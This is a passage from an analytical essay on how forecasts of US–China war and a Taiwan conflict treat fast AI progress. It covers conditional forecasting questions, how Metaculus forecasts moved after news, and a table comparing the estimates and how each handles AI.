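A forecast depends as much on how the question defines conflict as on who is forecasting. Improve the News' *Metaculus* (2026) lists a 10% chance of China attacking or blockading Taiwan in 2026 alone. That is nearly as high as the 11% from Hu and colleagues for a large conflict at any time up to 2030, probably in part because a blockade or a small attack would count toward the 10%.

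### Asking about war if AI progress is fast

Conditional questions could show directly how much AI risk a forecast includes. Forecasters would give the chance of war if AI progresses quickly, the chance if it progresses slowly, and the chance of each kind of progress. Suppose they put the chance of war at 20% with fast progress and 10% with slow progress, and the chance of fast progress at 30%. Their overall forecast should then be 13%, with fast progress adding three percentage points. If they instead forecast 10% overall, they would be leaving out that added risk.

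The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses this design for other risks. In May and June 2026 the institute asked AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 1% if AI remains a capable assistant, and at 5% if by 2030 it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. An earlier round of the same panel covered security and geopolitics, so the panel would suit a question about US–China war.

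The experts' explanations suggest why a conditional question works better than asking whether AI will "cause" a war. Some experts thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. The same would be true of a US–China war in the 2030s, with AI in the weapons and AI chips among the stakes. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* includes a market on whether any country will threaten or commit aggression because of an AI race before 2030. An explicit threat is enough for a yes, so even a high price would reveal little about the chance of war.

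The timing of the question matters because war can slow AI progress, just as AI progress can affect the risk of war. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a war over Taiwan before 2030, for reasons unrelated to AI, and that such a war always rules out fast AI progress. If there is no war, fast progress is 20% likely. The war then happens in about 6% of the worlds with slow progress and in none of those with fast progress, so fast progress would seem to reduce the risk of war even though it had no effect on it. Asking how likely war is after 2030, given the pace of AI progress up to then and no earlier war, would avoid most of this problem.

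Existing conditional questions on US–China war are about nuclear policy. Besides the one on a nuclear pledge to Taiwan, Metaculus has one on an American sea-launched nuclear cruise missile. Forecasters gave a 10% chance of war before 2035 if the condition was met and 4% if it wasn't. The condition has since been met. Only six people took part. A similar question about AI would need a much larger group before anyone could trust a gap of a few points.

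The usefulness of a conditional forecast also depends on which condition it uses. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute worked on conditional trees, sets of linked questions that researchers choose by how much each answer would change a forecaster's estimate of a final event. For US–China war, a question about what Chinese leaders believe might be more informative than one about AI test scores, since in bargaining theory the risk of war depends on what leaders expect.

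### Movement after AI news

If a forecast includes AI risk, surprising AI news should move it. The Metaculus forecast for 2035 fell from 17% to 9% between June 2023 and late 2024, while AI was improving quickly. The shorter time left accounts for about two of those eight points, and the rest is hard to explain if forecasters were mainly worried about AI. Over the next year the forecast rose to 15%. AI kept improving, but there was also a trade war, and China held more military exercises around Taiwan. The news stories that Metaculus listed beside the question in November 2025 were about arms sales to Taiwan and Chinese threats, although that list doesn't show what forecasters were thinking.

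Three readings in two and a half years are too few to separate these causes. A proper test would compare the forecast's movement in the week after each of a preselected set of major AI announcements with its usual weekly movement. It should also track a forecast that AI would affect less, such as the one for war between China and India before 2035, which was 19% in 2023. If the two forecasts moved together, the cause would probably be something other than the US–China AI race.

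A forecast that didn't move would be weaker evidence, because forecasters may have expected the news or may not have updated their numbers. The current value is also worth checking before making any adjustment, because a forecast from November 2025 predates the war with Iran and a year of rapid AI progress.

### How each forecast treats AI

In the table, "silent" means that neither the question nor any published list of causes mentions AI. Individual forecasters may still have considered it.

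| Forecast | Event and deadline | Estimate | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, November 2025 | US–China war before 2035 | 15% | Silent |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | US–China war before 2050 | 15% | Silent |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Active US–China warfare before 2027 | 2.5% | Silent |
| Hu and colleagues | Nuclear exchange by 2030 | 1.3% | Silent |
| Hu and colleagues | Large conflict across the Taiwan Strait by 2030 | 11% | Silent |
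| Manifold, via *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* | Invasion of Taiwan before 2030 | 37% | Silent |
| 80,000 Hours | Any great power war before 2050 | About one in three | Mentions it without a number |
| Wehsener and colleagues | Deadly US–China air or sea incident before 2028 | 19% | Mentions it without a number for its effect on war |
| Aylward and colleagues | Chinese attempt to take Taiwan by force within ten years | 70% of respondents | Mentions it without a number for its effect on war |
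| Yan | Direct US–China war by 2035 | Low, in words | Mentions it without a number |
| Lynch | Great power war in the 2020s | Avoidable, in words | Mentions it without a number |
| Burdette and Demelash | Preventive war over advanced AI | Unlikely, in words | Includes it explicitly |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-related catastrophe by 2050 (not limited to war) | 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid | Includes it explicitly |
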